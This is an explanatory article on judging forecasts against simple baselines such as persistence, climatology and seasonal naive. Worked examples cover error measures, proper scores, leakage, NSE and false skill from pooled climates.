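# Judging forecasts against simple baselines: persistence, climatology and the mean absolute scaled error

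## Forecasts, errors and the difference between accuracy and skill

A forecast is an estimate of a value that nobody yet knows, such as tomorrow's temperature, next month's hospital admissions or a shop's sales in the coming quarter. Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call verification, compares these estimates with what later happened. The result is usually an average error, which means little unless it is compared with the error of a forecast that took no effort to make. Such a forecast is called a baseline, or a reference, naive or benchmark forecast. The two most common baselines are persistence, which repeats the last observed value, and climatology, which gives the long-run average of past values, often separately for each time of year.

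Whether an average error of 2 degrees is good depends on how well a simple baseline would do. In a town near the equator where the midday temperature in a given month rarely strays more than a degree from 31, a forecaster whose errors average 2 degrees would do worse than someone who predicts 31 every day. On a continental plain in winter, where one week can be 15 degrees colder than the last, the same average error a week ahead would be excellent. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) report in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* that temperatures fluctuate several times as much at the poles as in the tropics, and that forecast errors are also larger towards the poles.

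Accuracy is how close forecasts come to outcomes, and skill is accuracy relative to a baseline. Forecasts may become more accurate simply because the weather has become easier to forecast, according to a reference page on verification hosted by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research; skill allows for this. For long-range outlooks, the baseline is often a 30-year average, according to the US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*.

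Decancq and colleagues tested AIFS, a machine-learning weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on temperatures ten days ahead. Over all the world's land, its typical error was 3.48 degrees, against 3.56 for climatology. During six major heat events, its error was 3.52 degrees, against 7.01 for climatology. The model was about equally accurate in both settings, but it had almost no skill in the first and halved the baseline's error in the second. The heat-event result needs some caution because the researchers scored only places and times where extreme heat had occurred. A forecast of the average was bound to miss badly there, and forecasters cannot choose their cases afterwards.

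It is just as easy to produce a forecast that has high accuracy but no skill. In the same study, a forecast that never predicted extreme heat anywhere was right about 95% of the time because extreme heat was rare, but it missed every case.

### Training, testing and the starting date

A small invented series of quarterly sales makes the remaining terms concrete. A forecaster has three years of data and must forecast the fourth.

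| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (training) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Year 2 (training) | 12 | 22 | 32 | 22 |
| Year 3 (training) | 14 | 24 | 34 | 24 |
| Year 4 (test) | 17 | 26 | 38 | 27 |
| Candidate forecast for year 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 | 23 |
| Error | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a negative error means the forecast was too low. Many statisticians subtract the forecast from the outcome instead, which changes only the sign. The horizon is the number of steps ahead being forecast. The candidate's 13 for the first quarter has a horizon of one, and its 23 for the last quarter has a horizon of four. Weather forecasters call the horizon the lead time.

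Years 1 to 3 are the training period, the data from which a method may learn. Year 4 is the test period, which the method must not see until its forecasts are final. This separation is easy to break by accident. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, showed this on a simulated random walk, a series in which every step is pure chance and no method can expect to beat repeating the last value. Their model split the series into slow and fast components and forecast each one. When they split the whole series at once, including the test period, the slow components carried information about the future into training, and the model's error was 3.12, lower than the 3.46 of the theoretically best forecast. When they redid the split using only the data available at each forecast's starting date, the error was 5.65, much worse than the baseline.

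A single test year also gives the candidate method only one error at each horizon, so an unusual year could make a good method look bad. The remedy is rolling evaluation, in which the forecaster moves the starting date forward step by step, makes new forecasts from each date, and pools the errors. In the quarterly series, starting dates at the end of quarters 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 would give five forecasts at every horizon and twenty errors instead of four. At each start, the training data may grow to include all values so far or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend rolling evaluation for series that are long enough, since a very early start leaves little data for training the method.

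More starting dates do not always provide proportionally more evidence. Decancq and colleagues scored 392 forecast runs from each machine-learning model, but all of them fell within six heat events, and runs that start a few hours apart cover much the same weather. For a claim about heat events in general, the effective sample size is therefore closer to six than to 392. Climatology's error was 7.01 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2.48 between events.

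### Averaging the errors

Three averages recur throughout the literature. For $n$ forecasts $\hat y_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the mean absolute error, the mean squared error and the root mean squared error are

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat y_i-y_i\right|,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

The MAE is the typical size of an error, in the units of the data. The MSE is in squared units, and its square root, the RMSE, is in the original units. The candidate method has an MAE of 4, an MSE of 16 and an RMSE of 4. The MAE and RMSE are equal here only because all four errors have the same size. Otherwise the RMSE is larger, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The CAWCR page gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts with errors of 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1 degrees, for an MAE of 2.8 and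 an RMSE of 3.2. The single error of 6 accounts for about a fifth of the absolute total and more than a third of the squared total.

The choice between absolute and squared error also determines which forecast scores best. If a shop sells 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 units of an item in every five days, in no predictable order, the median day has sales of 0 and the mean is 2. Forecasting 0 every day gives an MAE of 2.0, and forecasting 2 gives 2.8. The MSE is lower for the forecast of 2, at 12.4 compared with 16.4 for the forecast of 0. Raising a forecast slightly brings it nearer to every outcome above it and takes it equally far from every outcome below, so absolute error is lowest at the median, where half the outcomes lie on each side. With squared error, the effect of each outcome is proportional to its distance from the forecast, so the error is lowest at the mean, where the distances above and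 below have equal totals.

An uninformed forecaster can score better than an informed one when the error measure doesn't match the quantity being forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always issued the true expected value, while another, the pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61). When the informed forecaster issued the median instead of the mean, its absolute error fell to 0.86, below the pessimist's.

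The same problem can affect any comparison with a baseline. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every method by MAE but train only their own to minimise absolute error, while the competing methods minimise squared error. The problem is worse for items that sell rarely. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of products that sell on average 0.05, 0.3 or 0.6 units per period. With the usual distribution for such counts, the median is zero for all three, so always forecasting zero gives the best MAE, even though that forecast is useless for deciding how much to stock.

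Weather models have a similar problem. FuXi, a machine-learning model from Fudan University, had the lowest global temperature error in the tests by Decancq and colleagues, 8% below that of climatology on average over days 10 to 15. At 15 days, it forecast extreme heat over a total area only 24% as large as the area that had it, and it correctly forecast only about 4% of the extreme heat that occurred. The researchers attribute this to training the model to keep average errors low, which favors smooth forecasts close to the average when the future is uncertain.

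### Scores for probability forecasts

Many forecasts give probabilities in place of a single number, and these need scores of their own. The basic requirement is that a score be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they truly believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this as

$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q),$$

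where $S(P,Q)$ is the average penalty for announcing the distribution $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$. The score is strictly proper if only the true belief achieves the minimum.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Squaring gives the forecaster this reason to be honest, because with the absolute difference the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and still only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

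The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. It takes the Brier score of the forecast probability that the outcome lies at or below a threshold, and adds up these scores over all possible thresholds.

The weighted interval score (WIS) suits forecasts that consist of a median and a set of prediction intervals, the form in which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States. Each interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. The WIS is a weighted average of these interval scores and the absolute error of the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that with suitable weights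 it approximates the CRPS. Both the WIS and the CRPS equal the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so point forecasts and full distributions can be compared on the same scale.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data there is. A low score also does not imply skill. If an event occurs on 5% of days, a forecaster who says 5% every day has a Brier score of about 0.05, close to the perfect 0, but gives no information about which days the event is more likely.

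### Is an error of 4 good?

The candidate method's MAE of 4 measures its accuracy. Comparing that error with the average size of the series gives some context but is a poor guide on its own. *Error measures* calls an MAE of 15 excellent where demand averages 2,000 and a sign of a hard series where demand averages 30. By that standard the candidate does respectably, since sales in the test year average 27. But an MAE of 15 would be dreadful if demand always stayed between 1,998 and 2,002.

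An error of 4 is small compared with the quarterly changes in the training data, which are 8 or 10 units. It is large compared with the yearly change, since each quarter is exactly 2 units higher than the same quarter a year earlier. Whether 4 is good depends on how large an error a simple baseline would have made over the same four quarters.

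## Persistence: forecasting that nothing will change

The cheapest baseline for the quarterly series is its last known value. Sales in the final quarter of year 3 were 24, so the persistence forecast for every quarter of year 4 is 24. If $y_T$ is the last observation and $h$ is the horizon, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_T\qquad\text{for every } h\ge 1.$$

Sales were 17, 26, 38 and 27. The persistence errors are 7, −2, −14 and −3, and the MAE is 6.5. The candidate method does better, with an MAE of 4.

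Statisticians also call the persistence forecast the naive, no-change or random-walk forecast. As Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model*, it amounts to thinking that later values are as likely to be higher as lower, so a forecaster can use it without believing that the series will stand still.

### The series for which nothing does better

In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step. Suppose the steps $e_t$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The value $h$ steps ahead is then

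$$y_{T+h}=y_T+e_{T+1}+e_{T+2}+\dots+e_{T+h}.$$

Let $f$ be any forecast calculated from the series up to time $T$, however elaborate the method. Its error has two parts: the gap between $f$ and the last value, which is fixed when the forecaster issues the forecast, and the sum of the steps still to come. Those steps average zero whatever happened before, so the cross term drops out when the error is squared and averaged:

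$$E\big[(y_{T+h}-f)^2\big]=(y_T-f)^2+h\sigma^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $f=y_T$. Any other forecast raises the expected squared error by the square of its distance from the last value.

This result covers only squared error and forecasts made from the series' own past, so someone with other relevant information may still do better. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median outcome, which differs from the last value if, say, the steps are mostly small rises with an occasional large fall. The result still holds if the size of the steps varies from one period to another, as long as their average stays at zero given the past.

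Market prices should behave roughly like this, because if traders could easily tell that a price would rise tomorrow, they would buy today and push it up immediately. Nau examined the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from January 1999 to August 2009. The average daily change was 0.0000887 dollars, well under one standard error (0.000149) from zero, and the changes had no usable correlation with earlier changes.

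### How the error grows with the horizon

For a random walk whose independent steps have variance $\sigma^2$, the persistence forecast $h$ steps ahead has error variance $h\sigma^2$, because the variances of the steps add up. Its typical error is therefore $\sigma\sqrt h$, which is twice as large four steps ahead as one step ahead, and ten times as large 100 steps ahead.

In Nau's example, the daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.00775 dollars, so a forecast 20 business days ahead had a standard error of $0.00775 \times \sqrt{20}$, or about 0.035. The last rate was 1.418, which gave a 95% interval from about 1.350 to 1.486. When Nau estimated the standard deviation only from data since the start of 2008, a more turbulent period, the interval widened to 1.306 to 1.530. The central forecast was 1.418 in both cases, but the width of the interval depended heavily on how much history went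 into the estimate.

Many series do not wander off without limit. Temperatures, for instance, keep returning towards what is normal for the season. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, analysed persistence in a simple model of this kind. Each departure from normal is a fraction $a$ of the previous one plus a random disturbance, so values $h$ steps apart have a correlation of $a^h$. If the series has variance $s^2$, the error variance of persistence is

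$$2s^2(1-a^h).$$

With $a=0.8$, the error variance of persistence is $0.40s^2$ at one step, $1.18s^2$ at four steps and $1.79s^2$ at ten. For a random walk with the same error variance at one step, it would be $1.60s^2$ at four steps and $4.00s^2$ at ten. In the model, it approaches but never exceeds $2s^2$, the average squared difference between two states chosen at random. Always forecasting the long-run average has an error variance of $s^2$, so persistence eventually does worse than climatology.

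When a series changes slowly, persistence has low error at short horizons and is hard to beat. Scariolo (2026), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical–Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support*, describes persistence as an extremely strong baseline for soil moisture at short horizons and notes that studies often omit it.

### What each variant holds constant

Persistence assumes that the level of the series stays constant, while its variants assume that some other quantity does. In the table, $m$ is the number of steps in a season, $c_t$ is the seasonal normal at time $t$, $d$ is the average change per step, and $C_t$ is the power a solar plant would produce at time $t$ under a clear sky.

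| Variant | What stays the same | Forecast $h$ steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The level | $y_T$ |
| Seasonal naive | The value for each season | $y_{T+h-m}$ for $h\le m$, then the same season again |
| Naive with drift | The average change per step | $y_T+hd$ |
| Constant growth | The ratio of the last two values | $y_T\,(y_T/y_{T-1})^h$ |
| Persistence of the anomaly | The departure from the seasonal normal | $c_{T+h}+(y_T-c_T)$ |
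| Damped persistence | The rate at which that departure fades | $c_{T+h}+e^{-\alpha h}(y_T-c_T)$ |
| Persistence of cloudiness | The share of clear-sky power | $C_{T+h}\times y_T/C_T$ |

The seasonal naive forecast for year 4 is a copy of year 3: 14, 24, 34 and 24. Its errors are −3, −2, −4 and −3, for an MAE of 3. The candidate method, with an MAE of 4, beat persistence but not the seasonal naive forecast. If each value is last year's value plus a random change, the seasonal naive error grows in yearly steps. Its typical size is the same for all four quarters of the first year and $\sqrt2$ times as large throughout the second. The general formula, given in the textbook section *Prediction intervals*, is $\sigma\sqrt{\lfloor (h-1)/m\rfloor+1}$, where the brackets mean rounding down.

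The drift forecast continues the average past change, which equals the slope of a straight line from the first observation to the last. In the quarterly series this is (24 − 10)/11, or about 1.27 per quarter, which gives forecasts of 25.3, 26.5, 27.8 and 29.1 and an MAE of 5.3. The real growth is only 0.5 per quarter, but the line starts in a weak first quarter and ends in a stronger fourth quarter, so the estimate is too high. Nau shows the same sensitivity to start and end points in the S&P 500 share index, which rose by about 0.57% a month from 1950 to 2009. A ten-year sample starting at the height of the dot-com bubble in late 1999 would have produced a downward drift. In the quarterly series, drift works better combined with the seasonal naive forecast. Adding the yearly rise of 2 to last year's figures gives 16, 26, 36 and 26, with an MAE of 1.

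An anomaly is a departure from the seasonal normal. If today is 4 degrees warmer than usual for the date, persistence of the anomaly forecasts 4 degrees above normal for every coming day, so the forecast rises and falls with the season. In the sales data, the quarterly averages over the three training years are 12, 22, 32 and 22, and the last quarter was 2 above its average. Adding 2 to each average gives the same forecasts as seasonal naive, but only because these invented sales rose so evenly. In real data, seasonal naive repeats last year's anomalies, while persistence of the anomaly applies the latest one to every coming period.

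Most anomalies fade, and damped persistence allows for this. *Reference Forecasts*, a documentation page for the climate-prediction package climpred, defines it as an anomaly that shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the autocorrelation of the series. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.8, the 4-degree anomaly becomes 3.2 degrees after one day, 2.0 after three and 0.4 after ten. The forecast therefore moves from persistence towards climatology as the lead time grows.

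Repeating the latest output makes little sense for solar power, because output changes as the sun moves. Forecasters can instead assume that cloudiness persists. If a plant produces 420 kilowatts at ten in the morning and would have produced 600 under a clear sky, they multiply the clear-sky output at later hours by the ratio, 70%. If the clear-sky output is 800 kilowatts at noon and zero at midnight, the forecasts are 560 kilowatts and zero. A forecast issued before sunrise has to use a ratio from the previous day, because the ratio is undefined when the clear-sky output is zero.

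### Turning the flat line into a probability forecast

A single number cannot be scored fairly against probabilistic forecasts, so a persistence baseline also needs a probability distribution. The best-known example is the flat-line baseline of the US forecasting hubs for influenza and COVID-19, which collect weekly forecasts from many research teams. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the COVID hub created its version in May 2020 as a benchmark. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) call it a neutral model in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*.

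The median forecast is the latest weekly value at every horizon. The spread comes from past week-to-week changes. Suppose hospital admissions in five successive weeks were 100, 120, 110, 150 and 140, giving changes of +20, −10, +40 and −10. The forecaster adds the opposite of each change, which gives −40, −20, −10, −10, 10, 10, 20 and 40. This step, called symmetrising, removes any trend, here by bringing the average change from +10 a week to zero. Adding the symmetrised changes to the last value gives eight equally likely outcomes for next week, from 100 to 180, with a median of 140. Six of the eight lie between 120 and 160.

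For later weeks, a computer draws changes at random from the list, adds them up, and repeats this many times. The *cdc_baseline_forecaster* in epipredict (2025), written to reproduce the COVID hub's baseline, does this by shuffling past changes. In the example, the standard deviation is 23 one week ahead and 47 four weeks ahead, in line with the square-root rule. The final forecast consists of 23 quantiles with negative values cut off at zero. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues, 2026) describes this format and uses the method as a baseline for West Nile virus. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the corresponding baseline instead has the same spread at all horizons, estimated from the last five observations.

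The flat-line intervals have been too narrow for influenza. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) found that the 95% intervals contained the national outcome 63.5%, 84.9% and 71.4% of the time in the three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25. The 50% intervals contained it 32.7%, 10.5% and 35.7% of the time. A likely cause is that the method treats weekly changes as independent, although a rise in an epidemic usually follows another rise. Four independent changes of 1,000 in random directions typically add up to about 2,000, but four successive rises of 1,000 add up to 4,000.

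### Turning points

Suppose an invented outbreak has 100, 200, 400, 500, 400 and 200 cases in successive weeks, and one-week forecasts are issued in weeks 2 to 5. The persistence forecasts are 200, 400, 500 and 400, with absolute errors of 200, 100, 100 and 200. The constant-growth forecasts are 400, 800, 625 and 320, with absolute errors of 0, 300, 225 and 120. Constant growth is exactly right while cases are doubling but badly wrong once the outbreak slows. Persistence always lags by a week, but it never forecasts more cases than have already been seen in a single week. Over the four forecasts, its MAE is 150, against 161 for constant growth.

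Other forecasting methods lag too. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, forecast case rates in 306 US hospital regions and found that median forecasts tended to be too low when rates were rising and too high when they were falling. They regard this as typical of all forecasters.

Persistence forecasts do particularly badly in a season that changes direction several times. US influenza admissions in 2024–25 had two peaks several weeks apart, and Frutos and colleagues found that the baseline's national weighted interval score was 1.78 times that of the hub's combined forecast. In the two previous seasons the ratios were 1.43 and 1.36. A method that beats persistence in such a season may have done little more than follow the trend.

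Persistence can also look better than it is because its errors when a series rises offset its errors when the series falls. The errors of one-step forecasts sum to the first value minus the last, because everything in between cancels. Over a large number of forecasts, the average error is therefore close to zero for any series that stays within a fixed range. *Random walk forecasts of stationary processes have low bias*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, documents this. A low average error before taking absolute values is no sign of skill, since the forecasts can still be wrong at every step.

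### Strong seasons

On a seasonal series, the error of persistence depends on the season in which the forecast starts. The MAE of 6.5 came from a forecast starting at the end of the fourth quarter. Year-long persistence forecasts from the ends of the first, second and third quarters of year 3 would have had MAEs of 10.75, 4.75 and 9.75. A researcher could make almost any method look good against persistence by starting from the first quarter, when sales are lowest. Seasonal naive has an MAE between 2.25 and 3 from all four starting points, so it is a tougher and steadier baseline.

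### A chart that lags by a day

Charts of share-price forecasts often show the actual price and a model's one-day-ahead forecast lying almost on top of each other. A persistence forecast looks the same. If daily changes are unpredictable, as *Simple forecasting models* finds for a series of 4,006 daily values, the best forecast of today's price is yesterday's price. Training a model to minimise squared error pushes it towards this forecast, so its line becomes the price line shifted one day to the right. That shift is barely visible on a chart covering a year of trading.

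R-squared, the usual measure of fit, can also make a lagging forecast look good. It is the share of the variance around the series' average that a model removes. Over 250 days, a random walk typically strays so far from its average that repeating yesterday's price has an R-squared of about 0.97. Nau warns that a regression can have a large R-squared and still predict worse than a random walk. Subtracting yesterday's price from both the forecast and the actual price reveals a model that only lags, because its forecast changes are close to zero or unrelated to the actual changes.

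## Climatology: forecasting the long-run average

A climatology forecast gives all past observations equal weight, whereas a persistence forecast uses only the latest one. In its simplest form, climatology is the historical mean, repeated for every future step. Sales in the twelve training quarters average 22, so the forecast for every quarter of year 4 is 22. The errors are 5, −4, −16 and −5, for an MAE of 7.5, which is worse than the 6.5 of persistence.

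A third of that error comes from ignoring the season. A seasonal normal is a separate mean for each time of year, such as each quarter, month or calendar day. The quarterly normals are 12, 22, 32 and 22, with errors of −5, −4, −6 and −5 and an MAE of 5. All four normals are too low because sales are growing. They reflect average sales around year 2, the middle of the training period, and two years of growth at 2 units a year account for 4 of the 5 units of average error.

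A climatology forecast can also be a distribution instead of a single number. For the first quarter, the forecaster gives the past sales figures 10, 12 and 14 a probability of one third each. If sales are 17, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is 4.1, compared with an absolute error of 5 for the single forecast of 12. The distribution is especially useful for rainfall, where a few very wet years can pull the mean well above the rainfall in most years.

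### The base rate

For a yes-or-no event, the long-run average is a frequency. If a forecaster records each rainy day as 1 and each dry day as 0, the mean of these values is the share of rainy days. This share is the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, describe it as the most common reference forecast for such events. If the base rate is $\pi$, a forecaster who always announces it has an average Brier score of

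$$\pi(1-\pi)^2+(1-\pi)\pi^2=\pi(1-\pi).$$

Always forecasting an event's long-run frequency, p, gives an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time, 0.09 for one that happens 10% of the time and 0.0099 for one that happens 1% of the time. Because low scores are easy to get for rare events, Mason (2008) argues that comparisons of Brier scores must take the base rate into account.

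Someone who always forecasts a probability $p$ other than the base rate $\pi$ has an expected Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)+(p-\pi)^2$. For an event with a base rate of 10%, always saying 50% scores 0.25, nearly three times the 0.09 of the base rate, although neither forecast separates one day from another. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts can give all constant forecasts the same expected score. Under a proper score, the true probability must be the best forecast, so the base rate must score better than other constants. They suggest comparing a forecaster with the best score that any unskilled forecast could achieve, which under the Brier score is the score of the base rate.

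### Which average?

A forecaster who uses climatology has to decide how many past years to include. Suppose that the average July temperature varies from year to year with standard deviation $s$, independently each time, while the climate warms by $g$ degrees a year. If the forecast for next July is the mean of the last $K$ Julys, the expected squared error is

$$s^2+\frac{s^2}{K}+g^2\left(\frac{K+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

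The first term is next year's variation, which no average can remove. The second is the error from estimating the mean with $K$ values. The third comes from the age of the data, because the middle of the window lies $(K+1)/2$ years before the forecast year. The table gives the expected squared error for $s=1$ degree.

| Years in the average | No warming | Warming of 0.03 degrees a year |
|---|---|---|
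| 5 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 1.25 |

A longer record always improves the forecast in a steady climate, though the gains soon become small. In a warming climate, the 30-year average forecasts less accurately than the ten-year one.

Thirty years is nevertheless the official standard. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) defines climatological standard normals as averages over the latest 30-year period ending in a year that ends in 0, currently 1991–2020. Before 2015 it used periods that did not overlap, such as 1931–1960 and 1961–1990. It keeps 1961–1990 as the reference for long-term climate change, according to WMO's *World Climate Data and Monitoring Programme*. An old period is useful as a fixed point for measuring warming, but it makes a poor forecast.

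By 2026 the middle of the 1991–2020 period was about 20 years in the past, which raises the expected squared error of the normals to 1.41 in the warming example. A forecaster who knew only the warming trend would have an error of about 1.00, and so would appear to remove 29% of the baseline's error without being able to predict which Julys would be unusually hot or cool.

Warming has already caused problems for El Niño monitoring. El Niño and La Niña are warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific, and the traditional index measures how far sea temperatures there depart from a 30-year average. WMO says that recent values use an average that may be much cooler than today's ocean, which exaggerates warm departures. WMO's *Understanding ENSO Indices* (2026) gives the example of 2016–17, when the central Pacific was cold enough for a moderate La Niña but the index barely crossed the half-degree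 threshold. In February 2026, the US Climate Prediction Center switched to an index that compares the region with the rest of the tropics (*CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)*, 2026). This index depends less on the choice of base period.

A trend can also make a forecasting system look better than it is. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* examined forecasts of average European summer temperatures for 1983–2009, a period with a clear warming trend. The forecasting system had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees, 36% lower than the 0.215 for the distribution of all 27 summers. It was only 23% lower than the 0.179 for a baseline that drew on the previous summer's temperature. Siegert calculated both baselines from the same summers used to score them, so the exact figures need some caution.

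Separate averages for each time of year need more data, because each uses only part of the record. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, calculated the mean flow for each calendar day at about 4,900 US river gauges. They used at most five years of data, so each mean came from five values or fewer. These means were among the better of 17 simple baselines in the years used to calculate them, but did not stand out in other years. The researchers suggest that the short record may be the reason.

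In the quarterly sales series, whether the candidate method beats the baseline depends on which years the baseline uses. The candidate, with an MAE of 4, beats normals from all three training years (MAE 5), ties with normals from the last two years (MAE 4) and loses to last year's figures alone (MAE 3).

### An average that nobody could have known

Evaluators often calculate the average from the test data itself. Sales in year 4 averaged 27, and a constant forecast of 27 would have had an MAE of 5.5 instead of 7.5, but nobody could have known this average at the end of year 3. For any constant forecast $c$ and test-period mean $\bar y$,

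$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-c)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\bar y)^2+(\bar y-c)^2.$$

The test-period mean is the constant forecast with the lowest mean squared error (MSE). In the example, its MSE is 55.5, compared with 80.5 for the training mean of 22. The difference of 25 is the square of the 5-unit gap between the two means.

Computing the average from the test period makes the baseline harder to beat, especially when that period is short. With a single test observation, the average equals the outcome and has no error. The advantage almost disappears with many years of data from a steady climate. For probability forecasts, using the test-period frequency can also make a skill score improper, although this effect fades in large samples.

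*The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) argues that the data used to calculate a mean should depend on its purpose. An estimate of a river's true average flow should use all available data, including the test period, but a baseline model should use only the data that were available when its competitors were being built.

### R-squared and the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

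Several familiar statistics measure a forecast against climatology. R-squared, for example, uses the mean of the outcomes as its baseline. On test data, a forecast with an R-squared of 0 has the same squared error as a constant forecast of that mean, which is known only in hindsight, and a forecast with a larger error has a negative R-squared.

Hydrologists use the same formula under the name Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, to judge models of river flow. With observed flows $o_t$, their mean $\bar o$ and simulated flows $s_t$, it is

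$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t(o_t-s_t)^2}{\sum_t(o_t-\bar o)^2}.$$

*Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) describes the baseline as the mean climatology, which is the average observed flow repeated at every time step. Applied to the sales data, the formula gives the candidate method an NSE of 1 − 16/55.5, or 0.71, while copying last year's sales has an NSE of 0.83. Almost any forecast that follows the seasons will do well against a constant average.

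The same problem makes NSE misleading for comparing rivers. If snowmelt causes a flood every spring, the mean flow is a very poor forecast, and a model can score well just by getting the melt season roughly right. According to Ruzzante (2025), seasonal changes account for most of the variance in river flow in many tropical, alpine and polar regions, while irregular changes dominate in most others. Differences in NSE between rivers therefore partly reflect how seasonal their flows are.

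Coderre, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics*, tested this with model simulations for 960 North American river basins. They replaced the mean flow with each of 20 simple baselines, ranging from statistics of past flow to very simple models of how a basin responds to rain. The highest NSE scores were all in strongly seasonal basins. Against the best baseline in each basin, the highest scores were spread more evenly across types of river. In several strongly seasonal basins, the model had an NSE above 0.5 but did worse than the best baseline.

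Models can also score well without being fitted to the river in question. Seibert, Vis and Pool (2026), in *Setting the Bar*, report that simple models with randomly chosen settings can reach an NSE of 0.8 or higher, particularly in humid or snowy basins. In earlier work, such models scored below zero in only one in ten basins. A fixed pass mark for NSE would therefore be much easier to reach in some places than in others.

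As critics of NSE say, its values are hard to compare between rivers. One proposed solution is to report plain errors such as the RMSE instead. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) reply in *Comment on Williams (2025)* that this does not solve the problem, because plain errors also depend on how much the flow varies. RMSE tends to favour rivers whose flow hardly changes, while NSE tends to favour rivers with large regular swings. Using a baseline that follows each river's seasons addresses the problem more directly than removing the baseline.

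### False skill from mixing climates

Pooling data from places with different climates can make forecasts look skilled even if they only repeat each place's long-run average. Suppose an event happens on 90% of days on one island and 10% of days on another, and nobody can tell in advance which days those will be. A forecaster who always announces each island's base rate has a Brier score of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) on both islands. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of days from each, the event happens on 50% of all days, and forecasting 50% everywhere scores 0.25. Measured against that baseline, the forecaster has removed 64% of the error (1 − 0.09/0.25).

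The forecaster knows which island is which but nothing about the weather on any particular day. The pooled baseline's score of 0.25 consists of 0.09 from day-to-day uncertainty and 0.16 from the difference between the islands. The apparent skill is 0.16 divided by 0.25, and it grows as the climates become more different, even though the forecasts contain no more information about individual days.

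Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated this by simulating two islands where temperatures varied randomly around each island's mean. The event was a temperature above zero, and every forecast was a random draw from the island's own climate. Over 40,000 simulated days per island, three standard measures showed no skill when the two means were equal and increasing skill as the means moved apart.

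Hamill and Juras accept that evaluators can define climatology as the pooled rate and calculate scores against it, but argue that doing so leads to wrong conclusions, including about which models are better. Suppose that a new model on the two islands halves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.045. Skill rises from 0 to 0.5 against each island's own base rate but only from 0.64 to 0.82 against the pooled rate, so a large improvement looks modest.

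Combining time periods can cause the same problem. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, a river model has an NSE of 0.77 in one period and 0.75 during a later flood, but 0.80 over the two combined. Suppose flows are 1 and 3 in a dry season and 11 and 13 in a wet one. Forecasting each season's mean, 2 and 12, gives an NSE of 0 in each season. Over the whole year the mean is 7, the baseline's MSE rises from 1 to 26, and the same forecasts have an NSE of 0.96.

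### How to avoid it

The simplest remedy is to use a separate climatology for each place and season. On the two islands, the baseline's Brier score is then 0.09, the same as the forecaster's, so the apparent skill disappears.

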